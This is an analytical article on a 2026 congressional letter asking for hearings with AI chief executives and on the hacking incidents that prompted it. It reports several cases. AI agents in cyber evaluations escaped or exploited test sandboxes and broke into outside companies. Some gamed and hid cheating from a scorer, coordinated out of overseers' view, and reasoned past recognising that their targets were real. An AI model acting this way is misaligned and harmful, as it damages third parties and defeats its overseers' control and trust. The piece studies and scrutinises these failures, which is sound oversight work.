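# The August 2026 letter from House Democrats asking Speaker Johnson for hearings with AI chief executives

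## What had happened by 10 August 2026 to prompt the letter?

On 10 August 2026, nineteen Democratic members of the US House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas and Delia Ramirez of Illinois, wrote to Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican. They asked him to schedule open hearings at which the chief executives of the largest American artificial intelligence (AI) companies would answer questions under oath. Their main reason was a series of disclosures over the previous four weeks that AI models undergoing tests of their hacking ability had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations that had not agreed to the tests.

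Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) based their argument on OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The accompanying press release, Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026), added Meta, the owner of Facebook. By then, a British government institute had also reported a case, which neither the letter nor the press release mentioned.

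### Why developers test hacking with the safeguards off

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions with software tools over many steps. While a chatbot stops after answering a question, an agent works toward a goal by running a command on a computer, reading the result and picking the next command, and it may continue for days. Both can use the same underlying model, but an agent has additional software around the model that lets it act.

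Developers try out agents in a test environment, or sandbox, which is a computer system meant to be closed off from the internet and the company's other machines. They often measure hacking skill with a capture-the-flag challenge. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model gets a fictional scenario in which secret information, the "flag", sits on another machine in the network. The model must break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method it can find. Each attempt, called a run, leaves logs, which are stored records of what the model did, wrote and connected to.

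Developers run such tests to learn, before release, how much harm a model could do in the wrong hands and what safeguards it will need. Models on public sale come with classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor users' requests and the model's actions and block dangerous activity. Developers also train the models themselves to refuse certain requests. If a model scored low with all these safeguards in place, testers couldn't tell whether it lacked hacking skill or the safeguards had stopped it, so they remove some of them. Anthropic removed the classifiers and kept the model's ordinary safety training. OpenAI (2026) removed the classifiers and also used versions of its models that refused less.

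The reasoning is sound within limits, but it depends almost entirely on the test environment's containment. Anthropic concedes that the practice is safe only if the containment holds. Containment can fail through a zero-day, which is a software flaw its maker does not yet know about, or through a misconfigured network, and both happened in 2026.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July it published the first notice of the series, *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company wrote that earlier that week it had detected an intrusion into part of its production systems, carried out entirely by an autonomous AI agent. The agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the passwords and keys that one computer service uses to log in to another. Hugging Face found no tampering with the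 public models and datasets on its site.

Its own monitoring, which uses AI to separate real threats from routine alerts, had detected the attack. Staff then used AI models to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 logged events. They did not know whose model had carried out the attack. They rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the exposed credentials and reported the case to law enforcement.

Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that the models were its own. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released to the public that month, and "an even more capable pre-release model", and indicated that others might have been involved. The company had been running the models on ExploitGym, a set of problems that measures how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, but they got out through a zero-day vulnerability in a third-party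 program OpenAI used there and searched Hugging Face's servers for the test answers. OpenAI called the episode an unprecedented cyber incident and said that all the evidence pointed to the models being fixated on a narrow testing goal.

In its technical timeline of 27 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face also described the intrusion as an attempt to cheat. The company counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, most of which failed. The only customer content the agent opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face engineer who noticed that the agent sent every destructive cloud command in a mode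 that only simulates the result.

The most contested point was how long OpenAI had taken to notice what its agent had done. OpenAI wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, but did not say when. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* relays a Reuters report based on two sources. They said that OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face had gone public on 16 July, a week after the agent first tried to leave its test environment. The two companies first spoke on 20 July, after Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but did not specify them. After the members had written their letter, OpenAI confirmed in a technical report of late August that it had not known for a week, according to Fortune (2026).

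Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf told Reuters that the attack on his company began on 11 July, while the company's timeline starts on 9 July. The dates are compatible because the agent first went through other parties' systems. CTech, also drawing on Reuters, dates the escape to 9 July and the attack on Hugging Face to 11 July.

In an update on 28 July, OpenAI said the models had also got into four accounts on four other online services during the same episode, and into a few more during other tests. They had used two of the four accounts in the operation and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI did not name the services. Forlini reports that the agent had also used code that a customer of the computing company Modal Labs was running on Modal's platform, though Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. The unnamed pre-release model was a research prototype that OpenAI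 had never meant to sell and had since deactivated and encrypted.

On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the attack had forced the company to pause model training. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reported his remark and an open letter calling for US government action. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed the letter, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. A week later, OpenAI researchers said at a security conference that their agents had already compromised one of the company's internal systems in early July. The company had believed the problem was fixed, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

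### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to look through its old test logs. It started on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it published on 30 July. The review covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of these, Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation.

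The cause was different from OpenAI's. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was live because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside security-testing company whose test environments Anthropic was using. The models did not have to break through any barrier to reach the internet, and for most of each run they treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

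Three models were involved, one in each incident:

- Claude Opus 4.7 went after a real company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic considered the most serious impact of the three. In all four runs the model recognised at some point that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
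- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped software package in a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model then used to get further into that company's systems.
- An unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it concluded that the target was real, it stopped.

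The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. No one had caught them at the time. The two victims that Anthropic had managed to reach when it wrote its account had not detected anything either, and learned of the break-ins from Anthropic. (In August the company found a fourth case, from January, that its first search had missed.)

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That ratio probably shouldn't reassure us, because Anthropic did not publish how many of the runs had a live connection. Without that number, we can infer little about how often a model would attack a real system once it could reach one. Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what their makers intend. That seems fair for the research model, but it fits Opus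 4.7 less well. Anthropic itself wrote that Mythos 5 went to lengths that fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model took its surroundings to be.

### The British report, Meta, and the firm in the middle

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, followed on 4 August with its *Incident Report*, which described one hacking exercise that AISI had run 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

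In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project and invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided because a person was alert.

AISI's own security monitoring detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff shut everything down within about an hour. This was much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on to see what the models could do under realistic conditions, so no model had escaped containment. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. The actions occurred in ten of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent, a far higher share than Anthropic's, but most of them came from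 one sustained effort by one agent. In a number of runs, an error in the instructions had also made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means.

OpenAI disclosed another incident in its own statement about the British case. On 29 July, Irregular had told the company that a fault in the set-up of a capture-the-flag test had let OpenAI models reach the public internet. The models had compromised a website that shared a name with the fictional target, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

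Then, on 5 August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. According to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had again given the model internet access by mistake. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, used unnamed sources to identify the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reported that it had changed the victim's internal systems. This was the least detailed of the disclosures. The victim remained unnamed, and neither news report includes the date of the breach or who noticed it. Meta told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, that it would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts. In the same article Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said she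 was surprised that the companies had taken so long to spot such behaviour and had not monitored the tests in real time.

Irregular was involved in the Anthropic incidents, the Meta case and the second OpenAI case, but not in the Hugging Face or AISI incidents. The Tel Aviv firm, formerly called Pattern Labs, raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million, according to ComplexDiscovery. Its spokesperson said that all three clients had encountered the same fault in the test environment, that no issues remained open, and that none of it was a sandbox escape or "a sophisticated cyber action".

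That accurately describes how the models got online but, as The Record pointed out, is harder to reconcile with what Mythos 5 did once online. The firm declined to give details when asked whether the fault had affected any other clients, so on 10 August nobody outside it could say whether the list was complete.

Almost everything the public knew at that point came from the companies that had made the mistakes. The main exception was Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covered only what the company could recover as a victim. METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI models, had agreed to examine the OpenAI case with the research group Redwood Research, and was discussing reviews with Anthropic and AISI. It had published none of this work when the letter went out.

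### Washington in August 2026

The signers were in the minority party, and Republicans controlled the House, the Senate and, under President Donald Trump, the White House. No federal law set safety standards for frontier AI, the industry's term for its most capable models. Some states had passed their own AI laws, and in a November 2025 letter, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) had opposed efforts in Congress to stop states from enforcing them.

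The Trump administration preferred a voluntary arrangement. Reuters reported that in the first days of August the administration invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to discuss a newly finished framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models. The administration had not published the rules, and it told developers that the framework would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

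It was also unclear whether existing criminal law covered a break-in that no human had ordered. On 3 August the security technologist Bruce Schneier asked on his blog why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm of 1988, which was also an experiment that got out of control. Both parties were concerned about the incidents, and a group of Republican state attorneys general had already asked OpenAI to preserve its documents. The midterm elections, for every seat in the House and about a third of the Senate, were due on 3 November, twelve weeks after the letter.

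## What does the letter say, and who signed it?

The body of the letter is about 360 words long, in six paragraphs without footnotes. Casar and colleagues begin by asking the House to immediately schedule open hearings with the chief executives of the largest American AI companies. They ask Johnson to work with the "committees of jurisdiction", the House committees whose assigned subjects include the matter at hand, to arrange them.

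The next two paragraphs, about three-fifths of the text, deal with the security incidents. The members briefly described the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins and stressed that they had gone undetected for days in OpenAI's case and months in Anthropic's. They wrote that the incidents were serious in themselves and might also be "the canary in the coal mine" for much worse problems if the models continue to advance without regulation. They gave hospitals and banks as examples of institutions that could be in danger.

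In the fourth paragraph, the members write that AI threatens to displace millions of American workers. They say the industry's own chief executives have predicted unemployment on a scale unknown since the Great Depression, and that some employers already cite AI when they lay people off. In the fifth, they accuse Congress of failing to respond to any of this, and ask that the executives answer questions under oath and that the public also hear from independent experts. The last paragraph repeats the opening appeal to Johnson.

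### The argument

As premises and a conclusion, the case looks roughly like this:

1. AI models under test have hacked outside organisations, which is serious in itself.
2. These incidents may foretell much worse ones if the models advance without regulation.
3. AI also threatens the jobs of millions of American workers.
4. Congress has not responded to these threats.
5. Therefore the House should hold hearings at once.

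The members presented the incidents as fact and the larger catastrophe as a possibility. They relied on the executives themselves for the worst unemployment forecast. They were bluntest about their own institution, which they said had "completely failed to respond".

That charge is somewhat overstated, though it holds if responding means more than making requests and proposing bills. In late July, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of an AI system. On 3 August, Ramirez herself asked OpenAI for a briefing, together with Andy Ogles, the Republican who chairs her subcommittee, according to House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026). But The Next Web's *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (2026),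 which reported on the bill, found that by 10 August Congress had produced no hearings, subpoenas (legally binding orders to testify or hand over documents) or rules.

The premise about jobs is only loosely attached to the rest. The members wanted answers on three matters:

- how the incidents came about
- whether the companies had made mistakes or been negligent, and in what way
- which rules would prevent a repeat

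None of these questions is about employment. The paragraph on jobs gives Johnson another reason to call the executives in, but the case for hearings would be about as strong without it. Casar's interests may explain why the letter includes it. He is a former labor organizer, and three days earlier he had introduced a bill to protect workers from mass unemployment caused by AI. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, who also signed the letter, was one of his partners on the bill.

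The question about regulation also assumes that some regulation is necessary. The signers would accept that, but they were writing to Speaker Johnson, who had spoken in favour of light-touch regulation. The letter's only argument for a sceptic on this point is its warning that worse may follow.

The members also did not explain why Congress should respond with hearings in particular. They gave no reason to think that testimony would reveal more than the companies had already published, or that the chief executives would know more about a failed test than the engineers who ran it. Perhaps they thought the reasons were obvious. A hearing is a modest request and needs less justification than a new law.

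### What the members asked for and what they left open

The members asked for open hearings at which the company heads would testify under oath and independent experts would also appear, and they asked the Speaker to help get the committees to act. Open hearings would differ from the briefing that Ramirez and Ogles had requested a week earlier, because briefings usually take place in private. The members did not ask Johnson to summon anyone himself, and they did not mention subpoenas.

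On Wednesday 29 July, Casar had already demanded a hearing after news that OpenAI's agent had also reached a customer's code at Modal Labs, Common Dreams reported in *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. Anthropic disclosed its three incidents the next day. By 10 August, Casar wanted hearings with the heads of all the largest AI companies, and eighteen colleagues had joined him.

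Much of the request is vague. The members named OpenAI and Anthropic but not their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. They did not define "largest", so the request could cover companies that had reported no incident. They did not suggest any experts or name a committee, although several committees could claim jurisdiction. They also did not endorse a bill, not even Casar's own. They wrote "immediately" twice and "without delay" once but proposed no date, and the House was in its August recess.

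Some of this vagueness is probably deliberate, since a short, general appeal is easier for members to sign and leaves the details to the committees. The same group was more precise in its letter to Altman, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar published the same day. That letter has footnotes and numbered questions, and both company letters set a deadline of 24 August.

Meta does not appear in the letter either. It does appear in both press releases, Casar's and the Office of Rep. Delia Ramirez's *Ramirez, Casar Lead Call For Congressional Hearings With AI CEOs* (2026). In each, a sentence outside the quotations lists Meta with OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies whose models had hacked others. Meta had confirmed its case only on 5 August, when the letter may already have been circulating for signatures, but neither office explained the difference.

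The releases also give a slightly different impression of the members' concerns. Their longest quotation joins the sentences about a "clear risk", displaced workers and the charge against Congress, but omits the descriptions of the hacks between them, which take up most of the letter's second paragraph. Someone who read only that quotation would think the letter gave jobs as much weight as security.

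Several news reports went further from the text:

- Gizmodo's *House Democrats Want Tech CEOs to Testify Under Oath*, which relied on CNBC's account of the letter, had the members themselves refer to hacks by Meta's model.
- MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that they wanted hearings with Altman and Amodei. Both men would presumably be on any list, but the members asked for a category of people and not for these two.
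- The Next Web quoted the charge against Congress first and the request after it, and remarked that Casar's letter does not open by blaming the companies. That is literally true, because it opens with the request. But the companies' failures come next, and Congress has to wait until the fifth paragraph.

The letter to Johnson was also easy to confuse with the letters the lawmakers had sent to the companies. Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026) reported a call for hearings too, but attributed it to the company letters. Casar and Doris Matsui of California led those letters, which had more signers. Casar led the letter to Johnson with Ramirez.

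### Nineteen signatures

Nineteen members signed the letter, with Casar and Ramirez on the first page, fourteen others on the second and three on the third. Both press releases match this total. Casar's office wrote that he "led 18 members", counting Ramirez among them, while her office wrote that the two of them led 17. Casar's office counted the same way in *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident* (2026), where he led 28 members on a letter with 29 signers.

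This habit may explain the mistake in Becker's Hospital Review's *House Democrats demand OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs testify on AI hacking incidents*, which said the Speaker letter had 20 signers, the total if both leaders are added to Casar's 18. MLex's *AI CEOs should testify before Congress about security risks, House Democrats say* (2026) and Common Dreams both had the correct figure, 19, on the day. MeriTalk also reported 19, but it said the letter to Amodei had 23 signers when it had 22.

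The table below lists all nineteen signers, their committees, and any membership in the two main ideological groups among House Democrats, the Progressive Caucus on the left and the New Democrats nearer the centre. Most of the committee assignments come from the Clerk of the House's *Official Alphabetical List of the House of Representatives of the United States* (2025), dated September.

| Signer | Seat | Committees | Group |
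|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Casar | Texas 35 | Education and Workforce; Oversight | Progressive (chair) |
| Delia Ramirez | Illinois 3 | Homeland Security; Veterans' Affairs | Progressive |
| Yassamin Ansari | Arizona 3 | Natural Resources; Oversight | Progressive |
| Becca Balint | Vermont | Budget; Judiciary | Progressive |
| Joaquin Castro | Texas 20 | Foreign Affairs; Intelligence | Both |
| Jasmine Crockett | Texas 30 | Judiciary; Oversight | Progressive |
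| Valerie Foushee | North Carolina 4 | Science; Transportation | Both |
| Jesús "Chuy" García | Illinois 4 | Judiciary; Transportation | Progressive (whip) |
| Sylvia Garcia | Texas 29 | Ethics; Financial Services | Neither |
| Adelita Grijalva | Arizona 7 | Education and Workforce; Natural Resources | Probably Progressive |
| Ro Khanna | California 17 | Armed Services; Oversight; Select Committee on China | Progressive |
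| Summer Lee | Pennsylvania 12 | Education and Workforce; Judiciary; Oversight (in 2025) | Progressive |
| Stephen Lynch | Massachusetts 8 | Financial Services; Oversight | Neither |
| April McClain Delaney | Maryland 6 | Agriculture; Science | New Democrat |
| Jennifer McClellan | Virginia 4 | Energy and Commerce | Both |
| James McGovern | Massachusetts 2 | Agriculture; Rules | Progressive |
| Eleanor Holmes Norton | District of Columbia | Oversight; Transportation | Progressive |
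| Rashida Tlaib | Michigan 12 | Financial Services; Oversight | Progressive |
| Nydia Velázquez | New York 7 | Financial Services; Natural Resources; Small Business | Progressive |

Three entries differ from the Clerk's list. Grijalva took her seat after the Clerk compiled it, so her committees come from the Office of Rep. Adelita Grijalva's *Congresswoman Adelita Grijalva Secures Key Assignments on Education and Workforce* (2025). SkillsUSA's *Committees for the 119th Congress* (2026) suggests that Ansari had left Education and Workforce by July 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 1352* (2026) added Lee to Judiciary in June and another Democrat to Oversight, so Lee may have given up her Oversight seat.

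Eight of the nineteen signers sat on the Oversight Committee in September 2025, more than on any other committee. If Oversight held the hearing, those still on it could question the executives themselves. One of the eight, Norton, is the delegate for the District of Columbia. She can speak, introduce bills and vote in committee, but she can't vote when the House passes a bill, so only eighteen of the signers could vote to pass any law that came out of the hearings.

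Ramirez has the post closest to the subject, as ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Homeland Security subcommittee for cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. She had held it for less than four months, going by the date of the Office of Rep. Delia Ramirez's *Ramirez Statement on Being Appointed Top Democrat* (2026), 28 April. She was on medical leave when the letter went out. The Office of Rep. Delia Ramirez's *Ramirez Statement on Medical Leave* (2026), dated 29 July, announced that she would be away for several weeks for surgery and that her offices would carry on working. A note under the press release of 10 August attributes the letter to her office's work during the leave, so her staff presumably handled most of it.

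### Were there centrists among them?

Casar chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, a group of nearly 100 members on the left of the party. Fifteen of the letter's nineteen signers are on the caucus's roster, eight of them in leadership posts. Grijalva is probably a member too. *Grijalva wins progressive caucus backing in Arizona race* (Downs, 2025) reported that the caucus's political arm endorsed her when she ran for the seat of her late father, Raúl Grijalva. The roster lists her district only among the former chairs, which must refer to her father, who led the caucus before she was elected.

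The other large group is the New Democrat Coalition (2025), which calls itself the "strong voice of the center". Its political fund, the New Democrat Coalition Action Fund, lists four signers as members in *NewDem Members*: Castro, Foushee, McClellan and McClain Delaney. The signers therefore include centrists, but McClain Delaney is the only one of the four who isn't also in the Progressive Caucus. Sylvia Garcia and Lynch are in neither group, but that alone doesn't make them centrists.

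The New Democrat Coalition (2025) counted more than half of House Democrats as members when this Congress began in January 2025, but it supplied only about a fifth of the letter's signatures. The imbalance fits a May report in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that a handful of influential progressives were setting themselves apart from the party's centrists by taking a more confrontational line on AI. It may also simply reflect whom Casar's office asked first.

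All nineteen signers except Norton and Tlaib also signed the letter to Amodei. Two more New Democrats, Bill Foster of Illinois and Patrick Ryan of New York, signed that letter but not the one to Johnson. Neither Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, nor his deputy, Katherine Clark, signed the letter to Johnson. No Republican signed it either, although Ogles had signed Ramirez's request to OpenAI a week earlier.

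## Were the letter's claims about the security incidents accurate?

Casar and colleagues made four main claims about the incidents that outsiders can check, and all four were close to what the public knew on 10 August. They wrote that an OpenAI model had escaped from a test meant to have no internet access, and that it had roamed the internet undetected for days. They also wrote that Anthropic's models had "left the testing environment" in three incidents, and that Anthropic had missed the attacks for months. Most of the later evidence made the incidents look worse than the members had described. The only serious dispute is about the letter's wording on Anthropic.

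### The escape from OpenAI's test

The claim that a model had escaped was well supported when the members wrote the letter. They said it had "reportedly" escaped, but OpenAI itself had announced on 21 July that its models had escaped through a zero-day vulnerability. They also referred to "a model", although OpenAI had already said that more than one was involved.

OpenAI confirmed the escape in its technical report of 26 August. The agents had escaped through Artifactory, a third-party program that OpenAI ran on its own servers to supply them with software packages. The research prototype was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller share.

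The members' use of the singular also hides how many agents were involved. Each attempt at a test problem starts a separate agent, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them in the ExploitGym experiments that began on 8 July. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

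The members called that attack sophisticated, and the details support that description. According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the server instances that handle Hugging Face's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories. They went from initial access to administrator-level access in several clusters, or groups of linked servers, in less than 13 hours.

Wijk and colleagues also revised the early accounts of the motive. The agents already had a way to produce the test answers, so they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. Some tried to hide their cheating from the scorer.

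### How long OpenAI failed to notice

On 10 August the evidence for "without detection for days" was weaker. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had described automated activity over a weekend. OpenAI disputed Reuters' account that it had reacted slowly. The members' "reportedly" can be read as applying to this claim too, a useful qualification given the weaker evidence.

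OpenAI has since published the dates:

- **26 May:** Agents first reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around the same time, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it.
- **5 July:** After the agents had overloaded Artifactory, staff found signs that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it.
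- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests.
- **8 July:** Agents were back on the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity led OpenAI to investigate.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI took twelve days to find out what its agents had done, counting from 8 July, so the members were right about "days", but it took almost eight weeks counting from 26 May. "Without detection" doesn't quite describe those eight weeks, because OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the problem three times but didn't understand how serious it was. That is arguably worse than what the members alleged. OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

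Casar slightly overstated the facts in September when he wrote that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after both alerts. OpenAI did so after the alert of 27 June, but after the alert of 5 July it took the compromised server offline and resumed testing two days later.

The claim also applies only to OpenAI, since Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with its own monitoring. OpenAI even contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data, three days before it realised that its agents were responsible. (Reuters' sources had dated the first contact to 20 July.)

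### What the outside investigators could see

Independent investigators reported the figures of 1,200 and 700 agents, but OpenAI is the only source for the dates of the first breach and the two warnings.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They read the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning. OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. They did not investigate earlier incidents during training, the break-in at OpenAI's own systems, or the company's response. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and confirming its claims was not part of their task. OpenAI is therefore the only source for what happened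 on 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, though a company has little reason to invent warnings that it failed to act on.

The investigators disclosed other limits. The transcripts were so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable. Their data missed a small fraction of the activity. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them only thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They wrote that they had disclosed every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. METR took no payment, although the team used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also admitted that, while drafting, they had considered the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stood by their conclusions. Their counts are probably best read as good estimates.

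Both reports may omit some of the activity. On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026), a Connecticut Democrat, wrote to Altman about nearly 20,000 posts that outside researchers had found on an abandoned German website. The agents that wrote the posts identified themselves as OpenAI's and used the site to communicate for weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about this by June. If they are right, the members understated how long the agents were active on the open internet by an even wider margin.

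### Did Anthropic's models "leave" the test environment?

The members wrote that OpenAI's model had escaped but that Anthropic's models had left. Some press coverage did not make this distinction. Reuters, for instance, reported the same day that both companies' agents had "broken out of their environments".

That claim is wrong about Anthropic, because the connection was already open. Irregular called the open connection a misconfiguration, according to The Next Web. Anthropic took the same position on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), saying that the models had no need to "hack out" of anything.

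One could object even to "left". The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but this was a description of the environment and not an order to stay off the internet. As Anthropic later noted, none of the instructions defined which systems belonged to the exercise. So a model that followed the open connection was not crossing any line that its instructions had drawn. (Anthropic now asks its testing partners to phrase such limits as orders.)

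Still, both companies had believed the environment was closed, and the models ended up inside third parties' systems. The word "left" seems fair because it conveys this to an ordinary reader without implying that the models broke through a barrier.

The members were less accurate when they wrote that the models had left "to hack another entity", which suggests that the aim was to attack outsiders. In each case the aim was to win the exercise. Mythos 5 had no information that the security company existed when it published its booby-trapped package, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after mistaking it for part of the test.

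The letter's count of incidents was correct on 10 August, but the total is now four, involving seven runs. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter picked out 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the company found no further incident of similar severity.

### What did the models believe?

The misconfiguration explains how Claude got online, but not why it then attacked real systems. In July Anthropic said the models had done so because they believed they were in a simulation, as their instructions implied. It based this explanation mainly on what the models had written in their reasoning.

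Casar objected to this inference in a letter to Amodei on 2 September. By Anthropic's account, Mythos 5's reasoning had noted that publishing the package would be a real attack if its environment was real, and had then rationalised treating the environment as simulated. Casar argued that when a model can reason itself out of a correct conclusion, its written reasoning is not enough to establish what it believed. The members had asked for other evidence in August, and Anthropic had mentioned follow-up experiments without giving the results.

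Anthropic had already begun to change its account. Two days before Casar's letter, it wrote that the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two failures of alignment: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In a full assessment published on 9 September, it conceded that it "should have avoided making such strong claims" about the models' beliefs. Anthropic did not address the assessment to Casar, but it largely accepted his point.

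It also describes experiments in which Anthropic edited the evidence Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from various points in the original run. When the edits made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed individual outputs from the run, without the earlier context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. This suggests the model could interpret the evidence correctly but usually didn't during the task.

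The results for the other two models differ:

- **Opus 4.7** had correctly identified its target as a real company, so the simulation theory never explained its behaviour. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The assessment also notes that it had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **The research model** had stopped when it concluded that its target was real, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign. When the company reran the episode, the model carried on attacking in most of the attempts. Anthropic now thinks that the original outcome may have been lucky.

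These experiments don't show that the model was only pretending to believe it was in a simulation. If the belief had played no part, unambiguous evidence against it should not have stopped Mythos 5. The most likely reading is that the model accepted the belief too readily because it allowed the task to continue. This is the company's analysis of its own models, although it has published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others can check that case. It has not yet studied the January incident in the same depth.

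METR is supposed to provide an independent check under an agreement with Anthropic to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with broad access to transcripts and staff. It does not appear to have published its findings by early December. METR has since released two other pieces of work on Anthropic, but neither provides that independent check. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relies only on the company's own document. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) is about how much AI speeds up the company's research.

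### Did Anthropic miss the attacks for months?

Anthropic's dates supported this claim on 10 August, at least for the earliest incidents, which had gone unnoticed for about three months. However, the members applied "months" to all three incidents, and Casar's September letter dates the research model's break-in to June, which means Anthropic missed it for less than two months. A case that came to light afterwards supports the claim more strongly, because it went unnoticed for about seven months, from January to August.

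Anthropic explained the gap on 31 August, saying it had spent the spring strengthening its security but had given too little attention to evaluations, especially those in outside firms' environments. It monitored some high-risk tests live, but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Each of the seven runs involved 10 to 34 hours of activity, so live monitoring would have had plenty of time to work.

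Casar went further and argued that nothing suggested Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That claim is hard to refute because the company started looking for them two days after OpenAI's announcement, and its first search missed a case.

### From test environments to hospitals and banks

The members' most ambitious claim was their "canary in the coal mine" warning that such incidents could put hospitals and banks in danger.

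The best support is that Claude reached its victims largely by chance, through a shared name, an automatic download or a wide scan. None of the victims was connected with AI testing, and the models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A hospital with a matching name and poor security could have been hit in the same way.

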